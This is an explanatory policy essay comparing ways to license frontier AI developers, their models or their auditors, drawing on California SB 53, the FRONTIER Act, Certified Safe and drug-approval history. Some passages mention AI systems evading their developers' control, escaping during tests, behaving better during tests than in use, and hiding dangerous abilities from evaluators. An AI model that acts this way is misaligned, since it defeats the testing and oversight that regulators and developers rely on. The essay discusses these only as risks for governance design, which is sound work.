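# Licensing frontier AI developers or licensing their auditors: options for governing advanced AI releases

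## What are the options, and what does each one license?

Every few months, one of a handful of companies finishes training a new frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Someone then has to decide whether the company may use the model and whether outsiders may have access to it. Under United States federal law, the company makes both decisions. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a scheme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a trade-press report of November 2026, the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

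Proposals to give part of this judgement to somebody else differ in what they license. A government can license the company, approve each model, or license the outside organisations that examine the company. It can also require a review committee, like those in hospitals, to approve individual research projects rather than the company or its products.

### Which models and which dangers

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks. The word "could" matters because many of the checks they proposed begin before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a regulator to apply, and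 suggested using a very large amount of computation as a first way to identify such models.

Legislators have since set the threshold there. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would make the largest developers hire licensed assessors, uses the same figure. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while 20,000 such chips at full speed would need 58 days.

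A developer can calculate a number like that before training starts, which nobody can do for a model's danger. But as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged, a compute threshold can miss a leading model, because good data and better algorithms can also produce one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a frontier system by performance, as one no more than a year behind the best. That definition keeps up with the technology, but a company cannot be sure in advance whether its next model will count as frontier.

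The danger that most of these proposals address is catastrophic risk. California's law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model in one of three ways:

- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
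- it carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The House bill keeps both figures and adds help with cyber weapons. Other laws set different thresholds. This definition excludes harm from a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also examine addiction to AI and errors that harm individual users.

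Developers set out how they handle these risks in a safety framework, a set of rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding how to respond. A typical rule pairs a threshold with a response. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company will withhold the model until certain safeguards work. California requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and follow it, but each company sets its own thresholds.

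### Releasing a model, releasing its weights, and using it in-house

A company usually releases a model as a service, through a chatbot or an interface that other firms' software can use. The model stays on computers that the company controls, so if something goes wrong, the company can add a safeguard, block a user or withdraw the model the next day.

Releasing a model's weights differs from offering the model as a service. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The House bill therefore treats a release of weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment, even if the public has been using the same model as a service for months.

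A company's staff, and automated agents working for them, may use a model internally to write code or run experiments long before the public hears of it, and some models are never released outside the company. California's law does not count this internal use as deployment. AGORA's copy of the text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the third party gets it mainly to develop or evaluate it.

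Yet the same law's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. A thief can steal weights from a company that has released nothing, and a model can escape its developer's control during a test. As Brundage and colleagues write, harm can arise even when a model never reaches an outside user. To address this, California separately requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

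Under every option below, a check at release does not cover a developer's internal use of a model unless the law extends it to that use. This gap matters less for medicines, because a drug does no harm while it is stored in a warehouse.

### The options one by one

Registration is the least demanding option. A company tells a public authority who it is, who owns it and whom to contact, and nobody assesses its conduct. The legal wording can still resemble a licence. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing, but the registration clause gives officials no ground for rejecting a complete one.

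Certification is an organization's confirmation that a product or company meets a standard, such as a testing laboratory's safety mark on a kettle. A company can usually trade without the certificate. Anderljung and colleagues classed voluntary certification as self-regulation and thought it unlikely to be enough without government intervention.

A developer licence is a government permission that a company must hold before it may train or release frontier models. Just as the state examines a driver once and does not approve each journey, it could let a licensed developer release one model after another, as long as the developer met the conditions of the licence. Policymakers can choose how early the licence applies. Anderljung and colleagues raised the licensing of deployment and "potentially the development" of frontier AI, and a licence for development would apply before training began.

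Release approval covers a single model, which the company may not release without it. Drug regulators likewise decide on each new medicine, however good the maker's record. A current example is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to examine a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government did not finish the review in time.

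The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models today, does not issue approvals. It is a small unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, and it examines models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST, developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can assess the underlying capabilities thoroughly. The unit has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in the Associated Press's November 2026 report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

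In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework or the law. The model is the yearly audit of a company's accounts, in which an accountant checks the figures against the books and the accounting rules but gives no opinion on whether the business is wise.

An adequacy assessor judges whether the framework would keep the risk acceptable if the developer followed it to the letter. Suppose a framework requires a company to test its models for biological dangers once a year. A company that runs the test on schedule passes a compliance audit, but an adequacy assessor might object that a yearly test comes too late because the company changes its models every month.

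An adequacy assessor also needs a standard for "acceptable". Under the House bill, the model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. That is much harder to establish than whether a test took place. Writers often use "audit" for both kinds of work. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, define frontier AI auditing as both checking developers' claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards.

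An auditor licence is the government permission an organisation needs to carry out the examinations that the law requires. Many countries run roadworthiness tests this way. The state authorises private garages, and the motorist picks one and pays for the test. In AI, a licensed body of this kind is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO). The developer does not need a licence to operate, only a contract with an IVO.

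An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. The institution doing the research usually sets up the board. For example, a hospital ethics committee that must approve a drug trial before the first patient enrols does the job of an IRB. An IRB for AI would approve or reject projects, such as training runs or experiments with new models, so it could in principle act well before any release.

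### Four questions for comparing them

The options differ in who judges, who pays the judge, whether the judge can stop a release, and what the judge loses by being wrong.

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors and policymakers to urgently explore other payment models. The House bill lets developers pay their compliance auditors but forbids them to make the payment depend on the result.

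Outside evaluators report dangerous models, but the power to stop a release rests with the government. Under the House bill, a licensed assessor who finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with the same 72-hour limit, under which outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department. The department would have to ask a federal court to halt the model, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

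A licensed assessor that does shoddy work stands to lose clients and its licence, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites in the bill's favour. But it would rarely face a lawsuit, because the bill shields licensed assessors from claims over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

The table shows each option in its usual form.

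| Option | Who judges? | Who pays the judge? | Can the judge stop a release? | What does the judge lose by being wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Nobody; an agency keeps a list | Taxpayers or filing fees | No | Nothing; it makes no judgement |
| Certification | Private certifier | Developer | No | Reputation, clients |
| Developer licence | Government regulator | Taxpayers or licence fees | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing the licence | Public confidence |
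| Release approval | Government agency | Taxpayers or review fees | Yes, model by model | Public confidence |
| Compliance audit | Outside auditor | Developer | No | Reputation, clients |
| Adequacy assessment under an auditor licence | Licensed private assessor (IVO) | Developer | No; it reports to government | Licence, reputation, clients |
| IRB | Committee, usually the institution's own | Usually the institution | Yes, if the release needs its approval | Standing, authority to review |

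One law can combine several of the options in the table. The FRONTIER Act includes registration, compliance audits, licensed assessors and emergency orders from the Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts and one of the bill's sponsors. The bill would also override parts of the frontier-safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed.

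## How would a licence for frontier AI developers work?

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, president of the research institute RAND, told the US Senate Armed Services Committee that the country needed a licensing regime. He said AI tools above a certain size and capability should come with guarantees of security before anyone deployed them. On 16 May Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models much as regulators approve aircraft, quotes his written answers to the senators, in which he said OpenAI supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing requirements "common in safety-critical and other high-risk contexts".

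That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law. A developer would get a licence only if it maintained programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. A new oversight body could audit companies that applied for a licence, and would keep a public database of AI failures. These conditions describe how a company runs itself, so a developer could meet all of them and still build a model that nobody should release. A regulator would also need some way to judge the model.

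### A licence to release and a licence to train

In the same year, Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, described two possible licences, one for deployment and one for development. A licence requires a company to show compliance beforehand, whereas a fine punishes it after it has broken a rule.

A company would need the deployment licence to offer a new frontier model widely, and would keep the licence only while it met a set of safety standards. Under these standards, how the company could release a model would depend on the test results. If the tests found no severe risk, the company could release the model without further restrictions from the frontier rules. If the tests left serious doubt, the company would monitor the model closely for perhaps 12 months before treating it as safe. If a model was dangerous in some uses but valuable in others,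 the company could release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. An example is an assistant that can help to design vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape them. If a model posed severe risks that the company could not reliably reduce, the company would store it securely without releasing it and consider deleting it.

Anderljung and colleagues also wanted a development licence, partly because an unreleased model can still be stolen or used inside the company. Companies also have paid testers try unreleased models, so it is hard to say where development ends and deployment begins. A company may even keep a model private and use it to invent things to sell. To get the licence, a developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

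Licensing at this stage has a few precedents, including two in the United States where the research itself can hurt people. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and it must fly under special restrictions. Most people who keep certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the federal government, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and admit inspectors.

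Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They feared that licensing the models of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and they wanted governments to invest first in standards, tests and expert staff. The paper is therefore better read as an argument for preparing to license developers than for licensing them immediately.

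Whether the condition holds today is debatable. In August, Sexton (2026) wrote in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the catastrophic effects of AI were still theoretical but that the capabilities, especially in hacking, were not. That partly supports the first half of the condition. Supporters of licensed auditors dispute the second half, that nothing milder would work.

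### One model's passage through approval

*Certified Safe* describes the most complete version of release approval and also requires permission to train. Its procedure is modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft. The regulator is a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, which the proposal places in the Department of Energy as an example.

Suppose a company is planning a model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations to train. While its engineers are still choosing a design, they talk informally with the regulator about what capabilities they expect and how they might show that the model is safe. The company then reports how much computation it plans to use. Projects below 10^26 operations normally leave the process at this point, though the regulator can keep a smaller model in if its design is unusual. This company's project is above the threshold,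 so it continues.

The company may not start training yet. A certification board takes charge of the project. It consists of independent machine-learning experts, the regulator's senior inspectors and officials, and any consultants the board asks for. The company has to send it an application with five parts:

- a full description of the model, its training data and where the company intends to deploy it;
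- a timetable for training, with the number of operations at each stage;
- predictions of how capable the model will be at set points during training;
- the safety measures that will be working when training starts;
- the security of the data centres and of every other place where the company will keep the model.

The board will spend most of its effort on the predictions. A company can test saved copies of a partly trained model, known as checkpoints. Its application might predict that the halfway checkpoint will correctly answer between 60 and 70 percent of a set of hard biology questions, and explain why. The predictions determine how much protection the company must provide, which gives it a reason to be accurate. If it guesses too high, it pays for safeguards it did not need, and if it guesses too low, the board may stop the training run. An application will probably fail if the regulator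 cannot verify that its predictions are reasonable, and the company may not train the model without authorisation.

Once authorised, training usually lasts several months. The company tests each checkpoint while inspectors check that the company is following the approved plan. If a result falls outside the predicted range, the company must revise its later predictions and may have to tighten security. The board can also halt the run. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and that its makers expect to improve much further.

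During the same months, the regulator and the company agree on what the finished model must pass. The regulator leads the writing of a certification basis, which lists the requirements for this model, and the company writes a plan of experiments to test whether the model meets each one. Aviation requirements are very exact. For instance, a twin-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent at one stage of take-off, and its emergency lights must last ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs face extra conditions, and the Airbus A380, the largest airliner, had 32.

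AI regulators have no comparable code to start from. *Certified Safe* does not supply one, because a sufficient list would probably be longer than the whole report. It ranks compiling a complete list, and devising tests that prove each item, among the scheme's hardest unsolved problems. For now, the procedure is much more detailed than the standard a model would have to meet.

After training, the company runs the experiments and submits the results with a written argument that each requirement is satisfied. The regulator gets complete access to the model, including its internal workings. It repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the company in advance which ones, and may add private tests. The board then decides.

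If the board refuses approval, it can ask for more experiments or a better argument. If it concludes that the model cannot meet a requirement as it stands, the company can retrain the model, but must then repeat a large sample of the tests. The company can also ask to deploy the model somewhere less risky, where the requirement does not apply, for example to a limited group of customers rather than the public. Any deployment is illegal until the board approves it. This includes deployment to the company's own staff, which *Certified Safe* treats as a setting that needs approval, although with fewer requirements on matters such as bias. Most checks at release do not cover internal use.

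Approval consists of two documents. One lists the conditions under which the company may deploy the model, and any other deployment remains illegal. The other requires the company to keep testing the model after deployment, report incidents and admit inspectors. Approval does not need regular renewal, but the regulator can fine the company or suspend or revoke the approval. When the company makes a smaller fix, such as retraining the model to resist a newly discovered trick, it notifies the regulator, which may repeat some of the tests. Customers can usually keep using the model during this process.

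### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI campaigns against the building of superintelligent AI. Its short brief for American legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes turning the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, into an independent agency that would issue three kinds of licence.

A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law and the House bill. The developer would have to explain how it would manage the risks of the model's intended use and shut the model down if those risks became unacceptable.

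Cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. The threshold is low: about 100 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach it, but they would need more than three years at full speed to train a model that takes 10^25 operations. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports only on clusters a thousand times as powerful. A low threshold makes sense if the worry is that a developer will split a large training run among many small suppliers, but it would also cover many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

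The application licence is for firms that build products on a licensed model. They would declare the product's purpose and sector, such as medicine or banking, and obtain any approval that sector requires. The agency would automatically approve an application substantially similar to one it had already licensed, unless its capabilities had grown significantly.

ControlAI also wants outright bans that would apply even to models below the thresholds. No AI would be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape from the environment its operators had assigned to it, or improve or develop other AI systems. Under *Certified Safe*, by contrast, a company may in principle build anything it can show to be safe. The ban on AI that improves AI would affect daily work at the laboratories. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that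 models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Some of that code presumably goes into the next model, and ControlAI's brief does not explain where permitted assistance would end.

A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application. A bipartisan panel of commissioners would lead the regulator, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fees from the companies could help fund the regulator.

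### Should the government license the company or approve the model?

A government could license either the activity or the entity that carries it out, as Anderljung and colleagues noted in a footnote. The choice affects almost everything else in a licensing scheme. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the most developed case for starting from the company.

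The first complaint is about laws that select models by the amount of computation used to train them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it has more computing time to work on a question. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Training o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations, so a law with that threshold would not have covered it. The count itself is also disputable, because a company may use one model to write training data for another, or a training run may crash and restart from an earlier checkpoint. Somebody has to decide whether to include the extra operations, and a company near the threshold will prefer the answer that keeps it below.

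A licensing law would also have to define when a model counts as new. Developers keep retraining their models, combining them and building other software around them. Requiring approval for every small adjustment would be unworkable, but requiring it only for models built from scratch would miss large changes. The American AI Security Act, the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, would call for another review after "substantial" changes, and officials would have to decide what counts as substantial as the technology develops.

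Other dangers come from a company's practices or from its models in combination, rather than from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company that guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, and another that hires a saboteur because it did not vet its staff. A company might also own one model that acts skilfully on its own and a weaker one that knows how to make biological weapons. Both might pass when tested separately, because those tests would not reveal what the two could do together.

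One argument for licensing compares AI developers with banks. In American law a drug maker answers for each drug, and a drug already on the shelf does not usually become more dangerous because of something the maker does later. A bank's safe product can turn risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A widely used AI system is like the bank's product because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

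Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore apply the rules to any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier, so the rules would cover few firms. A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating related firms as one. They worry more that dangerous capabilities could spread to cheaper models, whose developers would fall outside the rules, and they acknowledge that they have no good answer to this objection.

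They do not call for a licence, however. Their paper is about who the law should cover, and it leaves open what the law should require. The possibilities they list range from publishing information to rules like those for nuclear power stations, which need an operating licence for each site and are constantly inspected.

Which companies a law covers is a separate choice from what they need permission to do. A law could identify companies by their spending and still require them to get approval for each model. It could also license both companies and models, much as the FAA certifies both the design of an aircraft and the factory that builds it. An AI regulator would have a use for both powers, because withdrawing a company's licence over one bad model would close the entire business, including the products that work well. But if the regulator could only approve models, it would have no power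 over a developer that lost its training methods to a spy.

### What the proposals of 2026 would let the government do

Amodei published his essay on 10 June 2026, alongside a policy proposal from Anthropic. He wrote that disclosure rules were no longer enough and that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". Quartz (2026) reported that he compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which must meet binding safety rules because they can kill many people.

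The central power in Anthropic's proposal is to stop a release. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that governments could "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Civil penalties would depend on a company's worldwide annual revenue and rise with each violation. Testing would be compulsory, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists cybersecurity and biological weapons among the risks to test for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as FAA-style testing, with a government that can block a deployment that fails or reverse one that has already happened. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier, in which the outside evaluator cannot block a deployment.

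A government can block a model by forbidding the company to release it, reverse a deployment by ordering the company to withdraw it, or deter a release by threatening a large fine. A company that is willing to pay the fine can still go ahead. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power of recall already controls releases in practice, since a company gains little by launching a product that officials will order off the market. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, but not for published weights, which the company cannot recall.

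Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists the licensing of evaluators among the tasks that Congress might reserve for the federal government, so it is compatible with a system in which licensed outsiders do the testing and officials hold the power to block. Anthropic's draft bill gives officials less power than that, since it leaves the decision to a federal court. Compliance with the federal rules would not by itself protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

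Under the proposal in Sexton's memo for Third Way, review would be compulsory, and a company could not release a model that failed. Either CAISI or licensed IVOs could carry out the review. A decision to block a release would be time-limited and as reversible as possible, and organisations that defend critical infrastructure could get a new model before the public does. Sexton complains that the FRONTIER Act, despite its audits, never requires anyone to decide before a release whether the model should go out.

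Sexton also says he does not want to give the government a standing veto, which seems at odds with a rule that keeps failed models off the market. He argues that the veto already exists, pointing to June 2026, when an export-control order effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 without a systematic evaluation. He wants officials to follow a published procedure when they use such a power, base their decisions on evidence, and treat every company the same.

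Under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, the National Security Agency's power to hold a model back lapses if the agency misses its deadline. This matters more than which agency has the power. An overworked regulator would let the model through under the bill but delay it under *Certified Safe*, which keeps a model unreleased until the board approves it. American drug law began with a similar deadline. The 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. By then drug makers also had to run clinical trials to show that their drugs worked.

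### The argument from harm that cannot be undone

The 1938 law followed a poisoning. In the summer of 1937, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company found a way to make a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections. The company's laboratory tested the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, and the company then shipped 633 crates. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze. After deaths were reported, the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect what was left, and they recovered 234 gallons. More than 100 people died, and many of the patients were children. A single toxicity test before the first shipment would probably have prevented these deaths.

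Supporters of licensing argue from harms that the law cannot remedy after a release. Most products need no permission, because the law can deal with the damage afterwards. A company that sells a faulty kettle has to recall it, compensate customers and pay a fine, and that prospect makes other companies careful. But this system works only if the harm is small enough to compensate, the company can afford to pay, and someone can still withdraw the product. A model that helped to start an epidemic would meet none of these conditions, because no payment would bring back the dead, the damages could exceed the company's value, and withdrawing the model would not stop the disease.

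Sometimes the company could not withdraw the model either. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms. The leak caused no catastrophe, but a much more capable model would have spread as quickly.

Wrongly holding back a safe model is a smaller mistake than wrongly releasing a catastrophic one. The company can release the safe model some months later, but it may be impossible to undo the harm from the catastrophic one. Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $200 million in delay and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The review is then worth its cost if it removes more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe, so a government could justify requiring it even if it thought catastrophe unlikely.

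Supporters of licensing argue that a company should have to show that its model is safe before releasing it. If the government instead had to show that the model was dangerous, the company could release it whenever the evidence was unclear, as it usually is with a new technology. The company also has the model, the test results and the engineers, so officials know only what it tells them. Competition gives it a reason to test less than the public would want, since it collects the profits while others bear most of the risk. Having to prove safety would also give developers a reason to invent better tests, which would get them to market sooner.

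The argument for prior approval is strong, and it applies in full to published weights, which the developer cannot withdraw. For a chatbot that the company can withdraw, it rests on the harm that could happen before then. Delaying a release can also do irreversible harm, if the model would have helped to find a treatment or to repair a security weakness before criminals used it. Sexton's plan to give new models to the defenders of critical infrastructure first would reduce the harm from unrepaired weaknesses, but it would not help patients waiting for a treatment.

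The hypothetical calculation also assumed that the review works. No test can prove a general-purpose model safe, and Sexton himself calls clearance an assessment, not a scientific fact. People find new ways to use a model, and to get round its safeguards, long after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and say that no model is safe in itself, which is why they would keep watching the company. In practice a regulator would have to accept evidence that fell short of proof, and whoever decided how much was enough would determine how strict the licence was.

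If irreversibility is the reason for the check, though, checking at release is late, because theft and internal use can cause harm earlier. Supporters who accept the argument therefore have reason to want developers to need permission to train as well as to release.

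## Could a regulator run developer licensing well, and whom would it favour?

An agency that licensed AI developers would have to judge the evidence they submitted, and developers or universities employ most of the people who can do this. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubted that the federal government could hire and keep enough of them. They noted that the Justice Department's programme on civil rights and AI listed one attorney and had requested 24 full-time staff. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, wrote that government agencies have more than 60,000 bank examiners. An AI regulator would need far fewer, since only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate.

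Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, argues for licensing but accepts that the government lacks experts. He suggests that an agency could start with contractors and partnerships while it builds its own staff. It could be part of the Commerce Department, which already tests models, or the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have powerful computers and experience with nuclear secrets. Smith thinks speed might matter even more than expertise, because the agency would have to react to breakthroughs as they happen.

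A regulator that hired experts would still have to decide which tests they should use. Guha and colleagues point out that safety standards work best when they reflect how people use a product. Crash tests, for example, imitate common crashes. A foundation model has no particular use, so there is no typical use on which to base a test. A licence that covered only catastrophic risk would avoid some of this difficulty, because the regulator could test for a few dangers and ignore the thousands of harmless uses.

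The regulator would still have to measure how much danger a model adds. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia. Results from 2023 chatbots are weak evidence about 2026 models, but a test still needs to compare a model's answers with what is already public, or it would flag information that anyone can find in an encyclopedia. Guha and colleagues also argued that closer checks on laboratories that make DNA to order might do more to prevent bioweapons than rules for models. That argument does not apply to hacking, which needs no laboratory.

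Regulators already have some experience of licensing AI. By August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, the first in 1995. It has also begun to explore letting the original approval cover later updates, as long as the maker describes the expected changes in advance and the device does not move to a different setting or group of patients. This could spare an AI developer a new application for every routine fix, but it would help less when retraining gave a model an ability that nobody had predicted.

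### What makes approval work for medicines

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. Each part strengthens the other. A company that cannot sell a drug without approval will test it as the regulator instructs, and more than it would have chosen to. Drug makers also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants to be on good terms with the officials who will judge its next drug. AI developers, which release new models every few months, would have the same reason to cooperate with their regulator.

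The system relies on six conditions, which the table compares with the state of frontier AI as Carpenter and Ezell described it.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | A molecule, which stays the same | Partly met; retraining or added software can change what a model does |
| Known companies | A named sponsor submits each application | Mostly met for leading developers, less so for firms that adapt their models |
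| Tests that measure the risk | Trials count known harms, such as liver damage | Not met for catastrophic harm |
| Testing that the regulator can observe | Companies must register a drug before they try it on people | Weakly met; developers decide most of what they share |
| Development that the regulator can observe | Insurers and licensed doctors make it hard to sell an unapproved drug secretly | Partly met; large training runs need data centres, but small changes do not |
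| A manageable industry and supporting professions | A limited number of firms, with doctors who enforce standards | Partly met; there are few leading developers, but no profession like medicine |

Carpenter and Ezell considered the lack of suitable tests perhaps the most important obstacle. A drug trial gives the same molecule to many patients and records what happens to them. An AI regulator has no series of past catastrophes to study, and nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong, so testers look mainly for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors' stress tests of American mortgage finance did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training may also teach an AI system to behave better during tests than in ordinary use.

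They also doubted that a regulator could enforce its testing requirements, which is difficult even for medicines. A study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 looked at 85 post-approval studies that companies had promised. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

These conditions can change. CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers give officials a better view than they had a few years ago. Drug approval took decades to develop. It started with a 1906 law that let federal officials inspect and remove most medicines only after they went on sale. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could learn in a similar way from lighter rules, such as compulsory incident reports. They acknowledge that a regulator cannot learn gradually from its mistakes if an early one is catastrophic.

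### How a fairly good test performs

Suppose developers submit 50 models in a year and one is dangerous. Suppose also that the regulator's test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

On average, the test flags 0.8 dangerous models and 4.9 of the 49 safe ones. Only about 14 percent of flagged models are dangerous, so a regulator that treated every flag as proof would usually be wrong. The dangerous model also has a one-in-five chance of passing.

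The next table shows what happens if the test improves.

| Share of dangerous models caught | Share of safe models wrongly flagged | Models flagged, on average | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Chance that the dangerous model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 5.7 | 14% | 20% |
| 95% | 10% | 5.9 | 16% | 5% |
| 80% | 2% | 1.8 | 45% | 20% |
| 95% | 2% | 1.9 | 49% | 5% |

A regulator needs both to catch more dangerous models and to raise fewer false alarms, and these improvements may require different research. Catching more dangerous models makes the public safer, but developers of safe models still wait in nearly the same queue. Reducing the number of false alarms cuts that queue by about two thirds without changing the chance that a dangerous model passes.

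The regulator might not notice if its test got worse. If models learned to hide dangerous abilities during testing and the test caught only 40 percent of dangerous models, the regulator would miss three times as many as before. But it would still flag 5.3 models a year on average, compared with 5.7 before. To notice the change, it would need a separate check, such as secretly submitting models it already knew were dangerous.

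A second test of the flagged models would clear many of the safe ones. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its mistakes were unrelated, about 1.1 models would remain flagged, and more than half of them would be dangerous. But the chance of letting the dangerous model through would rise from 20 to 36 percent, because either test could clear it. Two tests that rely on the same signs would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would clear fewer of the safe models than this calculation suggests.

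### What an official gets blamed for

The official reviewing five or six flagged models can make two kinds of mistake. If she approves a model that then helps to cause a disaster, everyone will know she approved it. If she holds back a safe one for a year, most people who would have benefited will never find out. A cautious official will therefore ask for another experiment, even when the delay is expected to do more harm than releasing the model.

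The best-known official in American drug approval is Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in countries that had allowed it. President Kennedy gave her a medal for the refusal, but officials don't get that kind of recognition for approving a useful drug six months early.

An agency's reputation has a similar effect. *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter's 2010 history of the FDA, traces much of the agency's power to its reputation among doctors, companies and politicians. A trusted regulator can refuse an application without fighting over every decision, which is probably why reputation belongs beside the six conditions in the table. A new AI agency would start without that trust and would have a strong reason to avoid an early, visible mistake.

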